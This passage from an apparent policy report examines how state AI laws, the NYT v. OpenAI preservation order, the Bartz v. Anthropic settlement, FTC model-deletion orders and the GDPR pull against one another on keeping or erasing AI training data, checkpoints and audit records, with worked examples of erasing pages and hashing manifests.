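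In September, Hochul accused the administration of ignoring AI safety and Republican leaders in Congress of leaving town early, WRFA reported. New York's registration portal and enforcement unit followed in November, and National Law Review's guide advises developers to prepare for January 1. The administration wants to stop states from regulating AI, and Illinois has placed the same limit on its cities. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that SB 315 reserves AI regulation to the state, so Chicago, for example, could not add its own retention rule.

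New York's DIGIT can designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as the state's. A developer that follows the designated standard satisfies the state rule if it also sends New York copies of its reports. The Act has no similar provision for records.

A federal law that replaced all three state laws would remove very little protection for training records, since the only information the states require developers to keep is what they redact. Losing Illinois's annual audits and New York's power to demand more information after an incident would matter more, because both could lead to better record-keeping. If Congress writes a national standard, it could require developers to keep records of training as well as tests for as long as a model is deployed plus five years, the period in the original RAISE Act.

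## Lawsuits and privacy rules that require keeping or deleting training records

A US court can order a developer to keep records that these state laws would let it delete. Under the federal rules of civil procedure, a company that faces or expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic files, and a judge can penalise it if they are lost. Copyright suits over training data therefore give American developers a stronger reason to keep that data than any of the state AI laws does. The duty covers only files relevant to the case and ends when the case does. A settlement or a privacy regulator may then require the developer to destroy the same files.

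### The New York Times preservation order

The New York Times, eight regional newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting sued OpenAI in New York, alleging that it trained its models on their articles without permission and that ChatGPT gives users copies of them. The claim about copies depends on output logs, the stored record of users' prompts and the model's answers. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI keep all of these logs, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI still had not told the court whether it would do so without an order. Wang's *Order* (Wang, 2025) of May 13 directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

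The court later clarified that the order covered consumer ChatGPT and the API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. *Sam Altman raises privacy concerns over judge's order* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) quotes OpenAI telling users that API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement were exempt. The order did not concern training data, checkpoints or the logs of a training run.

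OpenAI normally purges a deleted chat within 30 days. In a letter of May 14, OpenAI (2025) told the judge that the order forced it to disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. In an objection of June 3, OpenAI (2025) argued that chats contain details of family illnesses, household budgets and trade secrets, and that full compliance would take months of engineering. It already kept tens of billions of conversations, too many to analyse except by sampling. It said the newspapers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data was irrelevant to their claims. Up to 0.006% could therefore be relevant, which would be 600,000 chats out of ten billion.

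In a second *Order* (Wang, 2025), of May 16, Wang was worried about which chats would disappear. She describes a user who gets Times articles through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. Suppose 100 chats in a million contain copied articles, and users delete 10% of all chats but 60% of those 100. The remaining 900,000 chats include 40 with copied articles, a rate of 0.0044% instead of 0.01%. Sampling more of the remaining chats would not correct the error. Auditors of a training run face the same problem if engineers have deleted the transcripts of failed or embarrassing runs.

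OpenAI replied that the newspapers had no evidence that anyone deletes chats because they were infringing copyright. On June 26 the district judge, Sidney Stein, left the order in place and called it a "permissible inference" that some users would, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). OpenAI's point is fair, but much of the evidence for or against it would be in the deleted chats. The best answer was to sample deleted and retained chats to see whether they differ, as OpenAI proposed and Wang endorsed in May. That requires only a temporary hold on deletion. OpenAI had a stronger case on the API logs, because API customers cannot choose single logs to delete, but Wang kept those logs under the order too.

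Wang said in May that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025), and it lasted four and a half months. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty to save new data on September 26. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the newspapers had identified, wherever the users were. The two sides did not explain the European exception, but European privacy law is the likely reason.

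The dispute then moved to how much of the saved data the newspapers could have. An October update to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the Times still wanted the company to keep a set of user data from April to September. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised chats and refused to reconsider. If 0.006% of those chats were relevant, the newspapers would find about 1,200, which should be enough to estimate how often ChatGPT copies articles. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, a Times spokesperson said no user's privacy was at risk, while OpenAI said private chats should not become "collateral" in the dispute.

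### Bartz v. Anthropic

A group of authors sued Anthropic for downloading pirated books from the online collections Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) also requires Anthropic to destroy the downloaded files, and any copies that originate from them, within 30 days of final judgment. Anthropic must certify the destruction in writing to the authors' lawyers, but may keep copies it made by scanning books. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement and entered judgment on July 20, 2026, in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), so the 30 days would have ended on August 19.

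Anthropic does not have to destroy anything that another legal duty or court order requires it to keep. This exception could matter because the owners of 1,802 of the books opted out and can still sue. Authors who stayed in kept their claims over Claude's output. If Anthropic expects a suit over one of these books, its pirated copy of that book may be evidence.

The settlement does not cover trained models. One author asked the court to order their deletion, but the court found that this was outside the settlement's scope. Anthropic stated in the agreement that no part of either collection was in the training data of any commercially released model. This statement does not cover research models or models used only inside the company. If Anthropic trained such a model on the books, the tokenized training files would arguably be copies that Anthropic has to destroy, but the agreement does not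 mention them.

The agreement also does not require Anthropic to destroy records about the books. The two sides drew up a list with each book's title, authors, publisher, identifying numbers and copyright registration, but none of its text. An auditor who wanted to check Anthropic's statement about its commercial models could start with that list and the manifests of the models' training data. Matching by title alone would work poorly because text in a training set often has no title. Hashes of the pirated files would miss any text that Anthropic had cleaned before training. Hashes of many short passages from each book would work better, but Anthropic would have to compute them before destroying the books. Andrews reads the deal as a warning to companies that lack strong records of where their data came from, in *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion*.

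| | New York Times v. OpenAI | Bartz v. Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Users' prompts and the models' answers | Pirated book files and copies made from them |
| Duty | Keep it and store it separately | Destroy it and certify the destruction |
| Timing | New data from May 13 to September 26, 2025 | Within 30 days of final judgment |
| Main exception | European data, released in October 2025 | Files that another legal duty requires Anthropic to keep |
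| Trained models | Not covered | Not covered |
| Records about training data | Not covered | No duty to destroy them |

### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has ordered companies to delete models as well as data. In 2019 it required the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from data it had illegally collected from Facebook users, according to Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024). In 2021 it gave the photo company Everalbum 90 days to destroy any models developed wholly or partly with unlawfully collected user data. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote a statement that the commission had previously let violators keep such technology. CyberScoop counted five cases in which the FTC had used this remedy, including one against Amazon's camera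 company Ring.

Under the phrase "in whole or in part", a developer that kept 1,000 checkpoints would have to delete every one saved after the model first trained on the unlawful data, along with its optimizer state. A data-order log could show which checkpoints came earlier. If the developer added the data in the last tenth of the run, it could keep the first 900 checkpoints. But most training data is shuffled, and in that case the developer could keep almost none. If 999 unlawful documents were scattered at random, the first would appear on average a thousandth of the way through the run, about when the developer saved its first checkpoint. Logs and configurations are not models in the ordinary sense, so a developer could argue for keeping them.

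It is unclear how often American regulators will order companies to delete data and algorithms. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, an academic study, describes how regulators and litigants have extended this remedy beyond unlawfully collected data. But in Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*, Commissioner Mark Meador says people regard such orders as "the more extreme measures", although he does not rule them out.

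### European limits on retention

European law limits retention even if nobody sues. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets a company keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. This principle, called storage limitation, sets no fixed period, so a developer that wants to keep training text for audits has to name that purpose and justify the length of time. The law allows longer storage for research, statistics and archiving in the public interest, but a company's private archive for possible future audits does not fit easily into any of these categories. People can also demand erasure, for example if the company no longer needs their data or used it unlawfully, and the company normally has a month to respond.

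The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, applied these rules to AI in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024). Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining someone's data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. If a developer used personal data unlawfully in training, a regulator can order it to erase that part of the dataset or, where that is impossible, the whole dataset, the model or both. The measure must be proportionate, and the regulator may consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

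Keeping old checkpoints makes it harder for a developer to show that no personal data can be extracted. Choi and colleagues' memorisation tests suggest that an old checkpoint may reveal details about a person that the released model has mostly forgotten, so the developer would have to test the two separately. But the developer also needs records to show that personal data can't be extracted, because the Board expects regulators to review the developer's documentation of how it limited personal data in training.

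Copyright law adds a limit that also applies to text without personal data. Article 4 of a 2019 EU directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis), unless the owner has reserved that right. They may keep the copies only "for as long as is necessary for the purposes of text and data mining". Article 3, which covers research organisations and cultural institutions, also lets them keep copies to verify research results. A university that trained a model could rely on this to keep its data for replay. A company would have to argue that mining continues until someone has checked the model, while a publisher would reply that it ended with the last training step. The company's argument is plausible for an audit a few months after the run but weak for a ten-year archive.

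### Erasing one page from audit evidence

Suppose a woman asks a developer to erase her 700-token personal web page from its training data. The page is in sequence 4 of the toy data-order log described earlier, so the model trained on it in the second step. The developer's manifest lists the page's hash, web address and position. The developer overwrites the 700 tokens with filler instead of removing them, so that later text stays in place.

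After the page is deleted, an auditor can still see from the manifest that the model trained on a page from that address in the second step. If a copy turns up elsewhere, the auditor can hash it to confirm that it is the same text. The auditor can also compare the checkpoints from before and after that step, but can no longer read the page, search it for a phrase or test whether the model memorised it. If the developer arranged the hashes in a Merkle tree and kept this one, the auditor can still verify every other page against the root that the developer lodged with an outsider before training.

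Exact replay fails at the second step because the filler produces a different gradient, and the difference carries through the rest of that interval. Replay from the next saved checkpoint still works. In a run with 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, erasing a page that appears once therefore prevents exact replay of one interval, or 0.1% of the run. But if 1,000 people each ask the developer to erase one page, and the pages are scattered at random, only about 37% of the intervals (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) can still be replayed exactly. After 5,000 requests, fewer than 1% can.

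Erasing a page affects approximate replay less. In a 15-trillion-token run, one interval has 15 billion tokens, and the missing page is about one part in 20 million of that. The resulting error may be no larger than the rounding differences between processors. The developer can check this before erasing the page by replaying the interval once with the page and once with the filler, and recording the difference between the results. Later auditors would then know how large a mismatch to accept. At the $100,000 per replay given earlier, a developer could afford this only for a few intervals, such as those near a known change in behaviour.

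### Whether a hash is personal data

The surviving manifest entry may itself be personal data, and it plainly is if the web address contains the woman's name. A hash is harder to classify. Nobody can turn it back into the page, but anyone with a copy of the page can compute the hash and learn that the model trained on it. A 700-token page is far too long to guess, but if the erased text were only a ten-digit phone number, a computer trying a billion hashes per second would find it within ten seconds.

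Under the GDPR, data is personal if it relates to someone who could be identified by means reasonably likely to be used. The European Data Protection Board's January 2025 guidelines on pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, treat coded data as still personal if additional information could link it back to someone. That September, in a dispute between two EU bodies, the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data may not be personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone, even if it is personal for another holder. Neither the guidelines nor the ruling deals with training manifests. By the court's reasoning, a hash in a manifest is probably personal data for a developer that also holds the matching web address, but probably not for a custodian who holds only the root of the hash tree.

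The developer can weaken the link in advance by joining a secret random number to each page before hashing it:

h = H(page ∘ r)

When the woman asks for erasure, the developer destroys the page, its address and the random number *r*. The remaining hash still fits into the tree, but nobody can test a guess against it, so the developer has a good argument that the hash is no longer personal data. However, an auditor who finds a copy of the page elsewhere can no longer confirm that the model trained on it.

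### Ways to settle the conflict

Developers can avoid some of these conflicts before training starts. The Board suggests replacing names and email addresses in the training text with fake ones, and leaving a reasonable time between collecting a dataset and using it so that people can exercise their rights. If the developer does both before it builds the manifest, the archived text matches what the model trained on, and replay remains exact. But automatic filters will miss some names, and many people will learn about the dataset only after the model is released.

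For later requests, the developer can keep a record without the content, as with the list of books in Bartz. This protects the person or author best, but a developer could use an erasure request as cover for deleting a document that taught its model something dangerous. The developer should therefore log the date, position and legal ground of each erasure, but not the person's name. An auditor could then notice if erasures clustered around the training steps where a behaviour changed.

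A sealed archive keeps the content but limits who can read it, much as OpenAI had to store its deleted chats separately. As with archived checkpoints, giving each document its own encryption key would let the developer erase one document by destroying its key. For the 9.7 billion documents left after Ai2's filtering for Olmo 3, 32-byte keys would take up about 310 gigabytes. Sealed personal data is still subject to storage limitation, so the archive needs a purpose and an end date. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, makes a similar point about chat logs in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*: "You don't retain the data for longer than you need it for."

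The GDPR also has exceptions to the right of erasure. A company can refuse a request if it needs the data for legal claims. This would cover a page at issue in a lawsuit, but hardly a whole dataset kept in case someone sues. A company can also refuse if EU or member state law requires it to keep the data. The AI Act requires developers to keep a description of the training data but not the data itself, so it does not justify refusing to erase the text. A New York judge's order does not count as EU or member state law, and neither would a California retention rule.

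An EU law that required developers to keep training data for a fixed period would give them a firm ground for refusing erasure requests, but it would also override the wishes of everyone whose pages are in the dataset. A narrower law would be easier to justify. It could require developers to keep the full text only for the stages closest to release, or only after a serious incident, and to keep hashes and positions for everything else. Under that law, though, an auditor investigating a change in the middle of pretraining might find some of the relevant pages missing.
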